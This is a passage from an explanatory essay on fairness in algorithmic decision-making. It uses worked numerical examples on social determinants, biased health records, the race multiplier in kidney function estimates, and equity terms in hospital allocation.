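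Benthall and Haynes did not implement or test their design. They acknowledge that it might find groups that nobody would recognise as racial, and think this could be useful if it reveals discrimination that the law has overlooked. It could also find something irrelevant, such as the difference between a student quarter and a district of retired people. An employer who rejects applicants for being Black is acting on the race they perceive, so an auditor looking for this kind of discrimination still needs data on race. The design also requires sensitive information, perhaps including photographs, about everyone in the city.

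### Measuring conditions instead of identities

A designer can also ask what the segregated districts lack. Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, argue that fairness research has concentrated on personal attributes and neglected the conditions in which people live. Their definition of a social determinant has three parts:

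- It describes a context, such as a neighbourhood, an institution or a policy, and everyone in that context has the same value.
- Social forces such as public investment explain much of its variation between contexts. Pollution therefore counts if policy or wealth shapes who breathes it.
- If its value comes from adding up facts about individuals, the boundaries of the context must not depend on those facts.

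The definition is applied to American cities after redlining. In the 1930s, the federal Home Owners' Loan Corporation drew maps that graded districts partly by the race of their residents.

| Variable | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's race | Sensitive attribute | It describes a person |
| Zip code | Not a social determinant | It is a postal label, not a condition |
| Racial make-up of a redlined district | Proxy for race | The mapmakers drew the boundary by race |
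| Racial make-up of a zip code | Social determinant | The post office drew the boundary for other reasons |
| School funding per pupil in a zip code | Social determinant | It is a condition that policy shapes |

Distinguishing a label, such as a zip code, from a condition, such as the quality of schools, is useful because a city can improve only the condition. The distinction between a zip code's racial make-up and a redlined district's is less convincing. If the two areas cover nearly the same streets, the two numbers will be almost equal, and a model can use either to predict a resident's race.

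Using social determinants as variables avoids part of the dispute over whether race is a cause. An arrow from race to education summarizes what school boards, landlords and lenders did. A variable for school funding represents one specific part of this, which someone can change. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel to show why facts about individuals may not fully explain an outcome. Mary gets an A for an original essay, but her teacher had decided to award only one A, so the quality of her essay cannot fully explain her grade. Likewise, if a hospital funded only 300 places for extra care, a patient's low score does not fully explain why the patient missed out.

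Tang and colleagues used census data to show how much people of the same race and sex can differ. They grouped areas of California by the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks neighbourhoods by socio-economic disadvantage. The median annual income of African American women was $38,000 in areas with low deprivation, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in areas with high deprivation. A model that included only race and sex would treat all these women alike. However, the areas may not have caused the difference, since people with low incomes move to places they can afford. The index also includes measures of income, so some difference was inevitable.

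The evidence on breast cancer screening is less circular. The data cover about 45,000 patients from 2012 to 2022 at OSF HealthCare, a health system that applies the same screening guideline everywhere. White women in the most deprived areas had their first screening an average of more than three years later than white women in the least deprived areas.

The researchers then simulated 100,000 women in each region and gave 10,000 of them a first screening. They counted an early detection if a woman was screened at or before the age at which cancer developed. Giving all the screenings to the poor region produced 1,367 early detections when they followed that region's existing pattern of ages, and 1,461, about 7% more, when they followed the richer region's pattern. The simulation estimates what earlier screening might achieve but doesn't show how to get women screened earlier. Even if a clinic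 opened nearby, for example, women might still come late because they could not take time off work.

### A theorem about racial quotas

Tang and colleagues also prove a theorem about what can happen when a remedy considers race but not place. Their model has a rich region and a poor region, and minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor one. A selective college reserves a share of its seats for minority applicants that is larger than their share of all applicants.

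Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority and the college has 100 places. A proportional share would be 20 places. If the college reserves 40, the other 800 applicants compete for 60 places instead of 80. Those 800 include majority applicants from the poor region, who have the same bad schools as their minority neighbours but must compete with well-prepared majority applicants from the rich region.

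Under the theorem, the quota requires higher scores from majority applicants in the poor region than from minority applicants in the rich one, unless the rich region's educational advantage is large enough. A larger quota increases the advantage needed to prevent this harm. The harm therefore becomes more likely as the regions become more equal.

The theorem assumes that, within a region, race is unrelated to academic preparation. This rules out innate differences, as Tang and colleagues intend, but it also rules out racial discrimination within a school or neighbourhood. They acknowledge that such discrimination is important but leave it out to keep the model simple. There is evidence that the assumption is false. Benthall and Haynes cite research by the economist Raj Chetty and others, who found that Black children had less upward mobility than white children who lived on the same block,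 attended the same school and had parents with comparable incomes. The gap came entirely from differences between Black and white men.

If minority applicants in the rich region have faced discrimination at school, a lower cutoff for them may correct for it. The theorem is therefore a good reason to consider place in addition to race, but not instead of it.

### What a deprivation index can and cannot measure

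Many hospitals use a ready-made index of neighbourhood deprivation because few can measure every condition in a patient's neighbourhood. The Area Deprivation Index combines 17 census measures of income, education, employment and housing into one ranking. Officials and hospitals have also used deprivation indices, or proposed using them, to allocate vaccines and intensive care.

Health researchers have criticised the public version of the index because it does not put its measures on a common scale before combining them. Home values run to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while poverty rates are percentages, so home values can dominate the result. A district where 30% of residents are poor but homes cost $700,000 may rank as less deprived than one where 10% are poor and homes cost $150,000. A hospital in an expensive city could therefore overlook its poorest patients. Tang and colleagues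 also cite long-standing advice that no single measure of socio-economic status suits every health question.

Even a well-made index describes areas and should not be read as a description of each resident. Suppose a city has four districts of 1,000 people. In the most deprived district 400 people are poor, and in each of the others 150 are. A programme for everyone in the most deprived district would reach 600 people who are not poor and miss 450 who are. The same problem appears in the Californian figures. The median for African American women in the low-deprivation areas was $38,000, so half of them had less than that, though the index would class them all as living in advantage.

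When the label is biased, better predictions can be a misleading reason for a hospital to keep an index in its model. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical medical records, and half live in a deprived district and half in a better-off one. In each district, 150 patients need a hospital bed. All 150 from the better-off district get one, but only 100 from the deprived district do. The hospital trains one model with the index and one without it, using admission as the label.

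| Model | Score, better-off district | Score, deprived district | Average squared error against admission | Average squared error against need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the index | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.2125 |
| With the index | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.1850 | 0.2150 |

Adding the index improves the model's predictions of admissions but worsens its predictions of need. It lowers the scores of patients in the deprived district because the hospital failed to admit some of them in the past. The index would help if the hospital used it to estimate how many patients its records had missed. A hospital should therefore test an index against a separate measure of illness, and check the results for each district as well as for all patients.

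### When people and places influence each other

Social determinants are also hard to represent in the causal models that designers would use to analyse them. A standard causal graph cannot contain a loop, so a variable cannot be among its own causes. But neighbourhoods affect their residents' incomes, and those incomes affect the neighbourhood through shops, rents and school taxes. Young's account of families who move to the suburbs describes the same kind of loop.

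Standard methods also assume no interference, meaning that what happens to one person does not affect other people's outcomes. Suppose a job programme in a district of 1,000 people employs ten residents. The district hardly changes, so researchers can estimate what a job does for the person who gets it. If the programme employs 400, shops may reopen and rents may rise, and these changes would affect the 600 residents who got no job. Multiplying the result for ten people by forty would leave out these effects, some of which might be harmful.

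Designers can remove the loop by dating the variables, so that the neighbourhood in one year affects incomes in the next, which then affect the neighbourhood the year after. This requires several years of data and doesn't solve interference between neighbours. Tang and colleagues call for models with separate layers for individuals and communities. Researchers would have to compare many districts to use such a model, because a thousand residents who share one closed clinic provide only one example of a clinic closing.

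## Correcting records that discrimination has distorted

When no better label exists, a designer can try to estimate what the records leave out. This takes an error model, and the simplest has one number in it: the recording rate, or the share of people in need whose need the clinics record. Dividing the recorded cases by this rate gives an estimate of the true number. For the health service's 180 recorded cases in group b, rates of 60% and 80% give:

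180 / 0.6 = 300

180 / 0.8 = 225

If the designer assumes a rate of 60% and the real rate is 80%, the correction overshoots by 75 people, and the service's data would not show the mistake.

Designers can correct individual scores in the same way. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, describe a model in which clinics miss a share m of the people in need and wrongly list a share w of everyone else:

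score from the records = (1 − m − w) × true score + w

true score = (score from the records − w) / (1 − m − w)

Suppose clinics never list anyone wrongly, so w is 0, and a patient in group b has a score of 0.24. The corrected score is 0.40 if clinics record 60% of need and 0.30 if they record 80%. If one place is left and a patient in group a has a score of 0.35, the place goes to the patient in group b under the 60% rate but to the patient in group a under the 80% rate.

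This correction multiplies every score in group b by the same number, so it can move places from one group to the other but never changes the order of patients within group b. To identify the people whom the clinics overlooked, the designer needs rates that vary within the group. Suppose 90 of the 180 cases come from a district where clinics record 90% of need, and 90 from a district that lost its hospital, where they record 45%. The true numbers are then 100 and 200. A single rate of 60% gives the correct total of 300 but assigns 150 to each district, which is 50 too few for the district without a hospital.

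The best source for these rates is a separate measurement, such as examining a random sample of residents. Without one, a designer can fall back on an assumption about what the groups were like before the distortion.

### A theorem about groups that start out equal

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a fairness constraint can sometimes undo a distortion without anyone estimating its size. They modelled two kinds:

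- Under-representation bias means that some members of the disadvantaged group are missing from the data, at a rate that depends on their true label. Qualified people who never applied for a job are an example.
- Labelling bias means that the people are in the data, but some who should have a positive label have a negative one. The health service's unrecorded patients are an example.

Labelling bias seems to do more damage than underrepresentation. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), changing positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group had a much larger effect on how many of the group's positive cases a model found than leaving members of the group out of the data. A designer who suspects both problems should therefore check the labels before collecting more records of the same kind.

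The theorem assumes that, before the distortion, the best possible rule would select the same share of each group and make random errors at the same rate in each. The groups would therefore have equal base rates.

Suppose each of the health service's groups has 1,000 people, 100 of whom have high-risk symptoms. Of those 100, 75 need care, as do 225 of the other 900, so each group has 300 people in need. If the service wants to make as few errors as possible, and counts treating someone needlessly and missing someone in need equally, the best rule is to treat only the high-risk patients. This rule is wrong about a quarter of the high-risk patients, who don't need care, and a quarter of the others, who do.

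Clinics record all the need in group a and 60% of it in group b, whatever the patient's symptoms. The records for group b therefore list 45 high-risk and 135 low-risk patients as needing care. Fewer than half of the high-risk patients have a recorded need, so a model trained to minimise errors against the records would treat nobody in group b. The equal opportunity constraint rules this out because it requires the model to treat the same share of recorded cases in each group.

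| Rule | Recorded cases reached, group a | Recorded cases reached, group b | Errors against the records | Errors against real need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat high-risk patients in group a only | 75 of 300 (25%) | 0 of 180 (0%) | 430 | 550 |
| Treat high-risk patients in both groups | 75 of 300 (25%) | 45 of 180 (25%) | 440 | 500 |
| Treat nobody | 0 of 300 (0%) | 0 of 180 (0%) | 480 | 600 |

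Among the rules that satisfy the constraint, the one that treats high-risk patients in both groups makes the fewest errors when judged by the records. It is also the best rule when judged by real need, even though the model had no information that the records were wrong.

The method works because clinics overlook high-risk and low-risk patients at the same rate. The best rule reaches 25% of the real cases in group b, so it also reaches 25% of the recorded ones and passes the test on distorted data. Blum and Stangl then show that it has only two serious rivals, selecting nobody and selecting everybody. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population and e the error rate of the best rule. Let β₁ and β₀ be the shares of that group's positive and negative cases that remain in the data, and ν the share of its remaining positive labels that turn negative. The best rule wins if

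(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r((1 − e)β₁(1 − 2ν) − eβ₀) > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r((1 − e)β₀ − eβ₁(1 − 2ν)) > 0

In the example, r is 0.5, e is 0.25, ν is 0.4 and nobody is missing, so the two expressions come to 0.20 and 0.60. The model would select nobody if the upper condition failed and everybody if the lower one failed. A large advantaged group helps prevent both outcomes, because its records are accurate and selecting nobody or everybody would cause many errors there. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population, both conditions hold for any error rate below one third, however severe the distortion. In the example, a condition would fail only if group b made up more than five sixths of the population.

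Sharma and Deshpande showed that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's setting. They also proved similar results for data in which the error rate varies from person to person, up to a limit.

### Why other constraints can fail

Equalised odds closely resembles the equal opportunity constraint, but it fails in the example because it also requires equal treatment rates among people with no recorded need. The best rule breaks this requirement by treating 25 of the 700 such people in group a (3.6%) and 55 of the 820 in group b (6.7%). But 30 of those 55 do need care, and equalised odds counts them as false alarms because the clinics missed their need. If the people the clinics missed were absent from the data, equalised odds would work under the same conditions as the equal opportunity constraint.

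Demographic parity can exclude a perfect rule when people are missing from the data. Suppose half of each group is qualified for a job, but half of group b's qualified members are missing. A perfect rule would select half of group a but only a third of the remaining members of group b, which violates parity. Blum and Stangl concluded that parity was inadequate under labelling bias too. Sharma and Deshpande later found conditions under which parity recovers the best rule. The example in the table meets them, since the best rule treats 100 people in each group.

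Designers can also give group b's recorded cases more weight in training, until the weighted share of positive labels matches group a's. In the example, each recorded case would count about 1.95 times, and the model would learn the best rule. This method fails when two distortions offset each other in the share of positive labels. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 people in group b need care, clinics record that need for only half of them, and two thirds of the healthy people never enter the data. The data then contain 500 people, 125 of them labeled as needing care. That is the correct share of 25%, so the method changes nothing, even though half of those who need care have the wrong label.

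### When the groups were not alike

The theorem does not show that its assumption is true. If the records are accurate and group b has only 180 people in need, the constraint raises the number of errors from 430 to 440, because the service treats 100 high-risk patients in group b, 55 of whom do not need care. Blum and Stangl think it is sometimes reasonable to assume equal base rates, and cite alleged crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The assumption would be wrong for an illness that damp housing has made more common in one group.

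The assumption that clinics overlook people at random is just as important, and structural discrimination often makes it false. Suppose most of group b's high-risk patients live in the district that lost its hospital, so that the 180 recorded cases include only 15 high-risk patients. A rule of treating high-risk patients would then reach 8% of the recorded cases in group b and 25% in group a. Although this is the best rule, it would fail the equal opportunity constraint and would be rejected in training.

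The constraint can also exclude the best rule when the distortion is random. Sharma and Deshpande point out that, in Blum and Stangl's model, the same rules satisfy equal opportunity on the distorted data as on the true data. If symptoms predict illness less accurately in group b, the most accurate rule may identify a smaller share of that group's real cases and so violate the constraint.

Repeated distortion is harder to undo. Suppose two more institutions handle the records after the clinics, and each passes on only 60% of group b's cases. After two stages the records list 108 cases, and the constraint still narrowly leads to the best rule. After three they list about 65, and treating nobody makes fewer errors, measured against the records, than the best rule does. Sharma and Deshpande consider such simple error models insufficient to represent historical and cultural bias truthfully. The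 theorem therefore supports the claim that fairness and accuracy need not conflict more strongly than the claim that a constraint will repair a particular hospital's records.

### A race multiplier for kidney function

American medicine used a racial correction for many years. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories usually estimate it from age, sex and the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. At the same measured GFR, Black Americans have more creatinine on average, so the estimate understates their kidney function. The standard 2009 formula, set out in *Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit*, corrected for this by multiplying Black patients' estimates by 1.159.

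Nobody had established why creatinine levels differed by race. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the usual conjecture was that Black Americans have more muscle. But Sharma, Astore and colleagues (2025) point out in *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* that including height and weight in the formula did not weaken the effect of race.

The multiplier mattered most near a threshold. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a donated kidney once their estimated GFR falls to 20, and waiting time strongly affects who gets a transplant. Suppose the formula gives 18 without the multiplier. A white patient qualifies, while a Black patient with the same blood test result, age and sex gets 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 and does not. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs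 Without a Coefficient*, a study of Black patients with chronic kidney disease, found that they would have reached the threshold a median of 1.9 years sooner without the multiplier.

That study also found that the estimates were closer to measured GFR without the multiplier. *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates and the CKD-EPI Equation* disputed this using data from the same research programme. Selecting patients for low measured GFR makes any estimate look too high, and the estimates also looked too high among patients who were not Black. The analysis found no bias in the formula with the multiplier, and concluded that simply deleting the multiplier would introduce bias. More recently, *Clinical factors associated with biased estimation of glomerular filtration rate* found that the 2009 formula was nearly unbiased for patients of sub-Saharan African origin, whereas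 the race-free 2021 formula underestimated their GFR by 12% relative to other patients. An estimate that is too low can also cause harm, for instance if it leads a doctor to cut the dose of a medicine that the kidneys clear.

The multiplier may therefore have been about right on average, but it treated an unexplained average difference as a fixed trait of every Black patient. Sharma, Astore and colleagues found a possible explanation in the genomes of 18,979 people with mixed African and European ancestry and no diagnosed kidney disease. Higher creatinine levels were linked to variants near a gene involved in making creatine, which the body turns into creatinine. The main variant accounts for about 41% of gene copies among people of African ancestry and 0.1% among those of European ancestry. At that frequency, roughly a third of people of African ancestry would not carry it at all. If the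 variants are the cause, a multiplier based on race adjusts the results of many people who don't need the adjustment.

A different blood test avoids much of the problem. In *A conversation with Dr. Chi-yuan Hsu* (Siranosian, 2023), Hsu, a kidney specialist, reported that estimates from the protein cystatin C were about as valid as those from creatinine, without using race.

### Giving patients back their waiting time

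From 27 July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned formulas that include race. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, the ban did not help Black patients who were already on the list and had joined it late because of the multiplier. The OPTN's board therefore voted that December to restore the waiting time they had lost. Every kidney programme had until 3 January 2024 to look for affected patients and apply on their behalf, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

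Under OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), a Black candidate qualifies with documents showing that an earlier estimate was over 20 and would have been 20 or less without the race multiplier. Institutions can seldom correct a distortion this precisely. Because the multiplier was written down, a hospital can repeat the calculation on an old blood test and find the date on which the patient should have qualified, without having to guess a recording rate.

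From January 2023 to June 2025, 21,119 kidney transplant candidates were credited with extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports these figures from an evaluation by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, who compared transplant rates before and after the policy. The policy was associated with an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among other candidates. Rates then declined slowly at the same pace in both groups, so the decline probably had little to do with the policy.

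The effects of the restoration are hard to separate from those of the ban. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared the two years before the ban with the two years after it, a period that includes the restoration. The Black share of kidney transplants rose from 28.39% to 30.19%. Black candidates' chance of receiving a deceased donor's kidney within a year of listing rose from 23.71% to 26.91%, while white candidates' rose from 20.57% to 21.75%. Deaths on the waiting list fell in every racial group, so the fall among Black candidates cannot clearly be attributed to either policy.

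The correction also depended on records that some patients did not have. At one transplant centre, 104 of 274 eligible Black patients (38.1%) lacked the necessary laboratory results, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Another 26 had left the list, 26 already had a transplant and nine had died, which left 109 who got waiting time back. In *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026), the researcher Jesse Schold observes that patients with better access to care probably also had better access to old test results. The correction may therefore have helped least the Black patients whom the health system had served worst. Since September 2025, the OPTN has required hospitals to list in writing the sources they will search for old results and to document what they find.

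Someone who considers the multiplier accurate on average could object that restoring waiting time gave some Black candidates credit earlier than white candidates with the same true kidney function, and the evidence on accuracy does not rule this out. But the hospitals had no measurement to show which Black patients the multiplier was accurate for, and the others lost waiting time through no fault of their own.

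### Race and family history in cancer screening

A race term can also improve Black patients' access to care. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines the risk of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, of whom 53,805 were Black and 24,031 white. Most joined the study at community health centres in the southeastern United States.

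Doctors often screen people earlier if a close relative has had the cancer. In the study, 8.4% of white participants and 5.9% of Black participants reported such a relative. Black participants also answered "don't know" more often (7.2% compared with 4.4%). Yet 1.5% of Black participants developed the cancer within ten years, compared with 1.3% of white participants. Earlier research also found that white patients' family histories are better known and better documented.

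The researchers built two models using age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. One left race out, and the other included it and let the importance of family history differ by race. In the model with race, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.80 for white participants but by only 1.02 for Black participants. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of white participants. The model without race used a single family-history multiplier of 1.26 for everyone, and it underestimated Black participants' risk.

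Including race in the model raised the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Black people made up 69.1% of the whole sample, so the model without race had ranked too few of them as high-risk. Overall, the model ranked people only slightly better with race included, scoring 0.613 instead of 0.606 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

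Zink and colleagues conclude that under-reporting is an important part of the explanation, but simple arithmetic suggests that other errors matter more. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 Black participants have a family history that raises their risk from 1% to 1.8%, and only 59 report it. Only 41 of the remaining 941 people would have the history, so that group's average risk would be about 1.03%. Those who report a history would still have 1.74 times the risk of those who don't, compared with the observed 1.02. Mistaken reports would lower the ratio more. If half of the 59 were wrong, perhaps because people had confused one cancer with another, it would fall to about 1.3. The observed result persisted when the researchers coded the answers differently and when they adjusted for income, education and insurance, but they did not check the reports against relatives' medical records.

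The benefit also depends on an accurate label. The model could learn that a missing family history means less for Black patients because its labels recorded who later developed cancer. The health service's labels are distorted, so adding group membership would make its errors worse. Zink and colleagues give biased labels as one reason race adjustments can fail.

### Checking what a race term stands for

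Designers who want to use race in such a correction should name the mechanism that race stands for and try to measure it directly. If they have named the right mechanism, adding the measurement to the model should shrink the race term, and a perfect measurement should make that term unnecessary.

The muscle explanation for the kidney multiplier did badly on this test, since adjusting for height and weight left the effect of race unchanged. Height and weight measure muscle only roughly, but nobody had better evidence for the explanation. The genetic explanation has done better so far. When Sharma, Astore and colleagues adjusted for a score based on ten genetic variants, the link between African ancestry and creatinine almost disappeared. Their participants had no diagnosed kidney disease, so the test still needs repeating in patients near the transplant threshold.

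The cancer model uses race in two ways, and we can be more confident in one than the other. The difference in how well family history predicts cancer has a plausible mechanism with some independent support, and researchers could test it by comparing participants' answers with cancer registries. The higher risk among Black participants with no reported history is harder to interpret. Zink and colleagues attribute it to several causes, including unequal screening, access to care and environmental conditions, so one number combines the effects of causes that could change separately.

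Until someone makes these measurements, a hospital has to consider who a mistake would harm. If the cancer model overstates Black patients' risk, some of them will have a screening test they do not need. When the kidney formula overstated a Black patient's kidney function, that patient waited longer for a transplant. A hospital that keeps a race term should also re-estimate it regularly, because a correction for poorly recorded family histories introduces errors once clinics record them well.

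## Writing disadvantage into the objective or the constraints

A hospital can use accurate records to determine how much each patient would gain from care, but not whether a patient should get priority because institutions have failed that patient's group in the past. A designer who thinks such patients should get priority has to add an equity term, a part of the formula that depends on how the groups fare as well as on the total benefit.

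### Five forms of equity term

Suppose a hospital gives m places to group a and n places to group b, which is the same size but disadvantaged. Without an equity term, its model would simply

maximise benefit to a + benefit to b

A parity constraint keeps this objective but rules out unequal allocations:

maximise benefit to a + benefit to b, subject to m = n

A penalty allows a difference but charges the model for it:

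maximise benefit to a + benefit to b − λ × |m − n|

Here λ is the benefit the hospital would give up to narrow the difference by one place. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) puts a similar penalty on differences in spending per person in its design for a programme of free rides to court.

A weight makes benefits to the disadvantaged group count for more:

maximise benefit to a + w × benefit to b, with w greater than 1

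The weight can be based on something other than race. In one version of the ride programme, people who often encounter the police get a higher weight, because they are more likely to be jailed if they miss a court date.

Reserved places guarantee the disadvantaged group a minimum:

maximise benefit to a + benefit to b, subject to n ≥ r

The last form makes inequality itself the target. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, distinguish what the institution cares about, such as whether a borrower repays, from what the person cares about, such as income, health or days in jail. If W is the second quantity, measured after the decision, one version of the goal is

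minimise |average W in group a − average W in group b|

*Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy, 2024) describes another version that does not divide people into groups. It maximises the average of v(W), where v is a function that rises more slowly as W grows. If v is the square root, raising someone from 4 to 9 adds 1 to the total, while raising someone from 100 to 105 adds only about 0.25. Whoever runs the system normally has another goal to weigh against equality, such as profit, but *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) considers a decision-maker whose own objective is to reduce inequality.

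### One hundred places for two groups

Suppose the hospital has 100 places in its extra-care programme. The k-th place it gives to group a prevents 1 − k/200 unplanned admissions, since the patients with most to gain come first. In group b the k-th place prevents only 0.8 − k/200, because the clinics are farther away and patients miss more appointments. If we treat places as divisible, which raises each total by 0.25, the benefits are

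admissions prevented in group a = m − m²/400

admissions prevented in group b = 0.8n − n²/400

To prevent as many admissions as possible, the hospital should give each place to whichever group would gain more from it, until the next place would do equal good in both:

1 − m/200 = 0.8 − n/200

With 100 places in all, m is 70 and n is 30. The table compares this allocation with what the equity terms produce.

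| Rule | Places, group a | Places, group b | Prevented, group a | Prevented, group b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 70 | 30 | 57.75 | 21.75 | 79.5 |
| Penalty of λ = 0.05, or 40 places reserved for group b | 60 | 40 | 51 | 28 | 79 |
| Weight of about 1.36 on group b, or a parity constraint | 50 | 50 | 43.75 | 33.75 | 77.5 |
| Fill every place and equalise the admissions prevented | 42.3 | 57.7 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 75.7 |

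The weight that produces an equal split is the one that makes the fiftieth place worth the same in both groups:

w × (0.8 − 50/200) = 1 − 50/200, so w = 0.75/0.55 ≈ 1.36

Rules in the same row give the same allocation only while the numbers stay as they are. If another clinic closes in group b's district and the 0.8 falls to 0.6, the parity constraint still gives group b 50 places and the reserve still gives it 40. Under the weight of 1.36, its share drops to about 27, because the weight multiplies a benefit that is now smaller. A weight that looks generous can therefore give a group fewer places as institutions serve it worse.

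Kasy and Abebe also work backwards from an institution's decisions to the weights that would justify them. If the hospital gives group a 80 places and group b 20, one more place would prevent 0.6 admissions if it went to group a and 0.7 if it went to group b. The hospital is acting as if preventing an admission in group b were worth 0.6/0.7, or about 86%, of preventing one in group a. Kasy and Abebe treat these implied weights as a measure of social power. An auditor can calculate them even if nobody at the hospital chose a weight.

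### Giving the model the option to remove the barrier

All the rules in the table leave group b's clinics where they are. If the hospital provided transport that removed the 0.2 gap, a place would do as much good in either group. The best split would then be equal, and the programme would prevent 87.5 admissions, before counting the cost of transport. Even if the hospital kept the original split of 70 and 30, the programme would prevent 85.5, and nobody in group a would lose a place.

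Transport might still be too expensive. If the hospital had to pay for it by cutting places, it could cut 10 and split the other 90 equally, which would prevent 79.9 admissions, slightly more than the best it can do without transport. If it had to cut 11, it would prevent fewer admissions than it could without transport.

No value of λ or w would lead the model to suggest transport, because the model chooses only m and n. The designer has to add the option, here as a variable t that is 1 if the hospital provides transport and 0 if it does not:

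maximise m − m²/400 + (0.8 + 0.2t) × n − n²/400 − cost × t

Somebody also has to estimate what transport would cost and how much of the gap it would close. The court programme has a similar limitation, because its model can recommend only the actions it is given. Those include rides, but not other remedies that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note, such as discouraging judges from jailing people who miss a court date.

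### Choosing by consequences

The ride programme is part of a wider argument that designers should decide which results they want and then find the policy that produces them, instead of starting from a parity rule. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used 22,283 cases from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, and assumed that a ride costs $5 a mile and that everyone who gets one appears in court. With a budget of $80,000, the policy that produces the most appearances would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. Vietnamese residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, so each ride costs more. The gap arises without any preference for white clients in the formula, because the county is segregated and its main courthouse is in one place.

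The county has to decide how many court appearances to give up to narrow such a gap. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) simulated a city like Boston, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse than white residents. The policy that maximized appearances brought 730 more people to court and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides brought 710 more people to court. Of 144 Americans surveyed, only 19% chose the policy with the most appearances. The most common choice was an equal split, but many people wanted Black residents to get more than half. A parity rule would have matched the most common choice, though the respondents were not the people facing jail, and the researchers treat such surveys as only one input to a decision.

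Their case against parity is stronger in medicine. They estimated the risk of diabetes for 18,000 American adults from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. Earlier research suggested that screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5%. By that standard, doctors should screen 93% of Asian, 90% of Hispanic, 88% of Black and 76% of white patients.

A parity constraint would forbid this. Doctors could satisfy it by screening the riskiest 85% of each group, roughly the overall screening rate. The threshold would rise to about 2.5% for Asian patients and fall to about 1% for white patients. Asian patients with a risk of 2% would miss a test they should have, and white patients with a risk of 1.2% would take time off work for a test they probably don't need. Doctors would screen all three minority groups less than under the single threshold.

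Equalising missed cases has a similar effect. Among patients with diabetes, the single threshold misses 1.7% of white patients and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients. Doctors could bring both rates to 0.7% by setting the threshold at 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients, but they would again have to turn away Asian patients who would benefit. The groups differ in how many people are far above the threshold, so applying the same sound rule to everyone produces different rates of missed cases.

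Diabetes tests are not scarce in this example, so leaving an Asian patient untested does not free up a test for a white patient. The parity constraint only makes decisions worse for both groups. When places are limited, as in the court programme, a constraint moves a benefit from one person to another, and someone who cares about past disadvantage may think that worth the loss in total benefit.

### Making the better-off group worse off

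A model can also satisfy a parity constraint by harming one group without helping the other, which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call levelling down. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The designers first reclassify some Black patients from low to high risk, choosing those about whom the system is least certain. This finds more cancers but raises more false alarms, which become unacceptable before the gap closes. The designers could still close it by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk, but the system would miss more white patients' cancers and no Black patient would be better off.

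The usual methods for meeting a parity constraint raise the worse-off group's rate and lower the other group's, because the constraint requires the two rates to be equal but doesn't set their level. The methods look for the equal rates that reduce accuracy the least. Changing decisions in uncertain cases reduces accuracy only a little, and both groups have such cases. Raising the worse-off group's rate all the way to the other group's would mean changing decisions about which the system is more confident.

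Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In their tests, the toolkits reduced the gap between men and women partly by making results worse for the group that had been ahead. Users could easily overlook this because developers usually report only the size of the gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite an analysis of image recognition in which most fairness methods reduced the number of true cases found in every group.

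Levelling down predates machine learning. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access to pools, but Black residents had gained nothing.

In the example with 100 places, parity helps group b by giving it 20 more places than the rule that maximises the total. But suppose only 20 people in group b can reach a clinic. Requiring m to equal n then limits group a to 20 places as well, leaves 60 empty and prevents 34 admissions. If the hospital gave the other 80 places to group a, it would prevent 79 in total. The constraint therefore leads to 45 more admissions from group a and does nothing for group b. Minimising inequality can be even worse if the hospital does not have to fill its places, because treating nobody leaves no difference in benefits.

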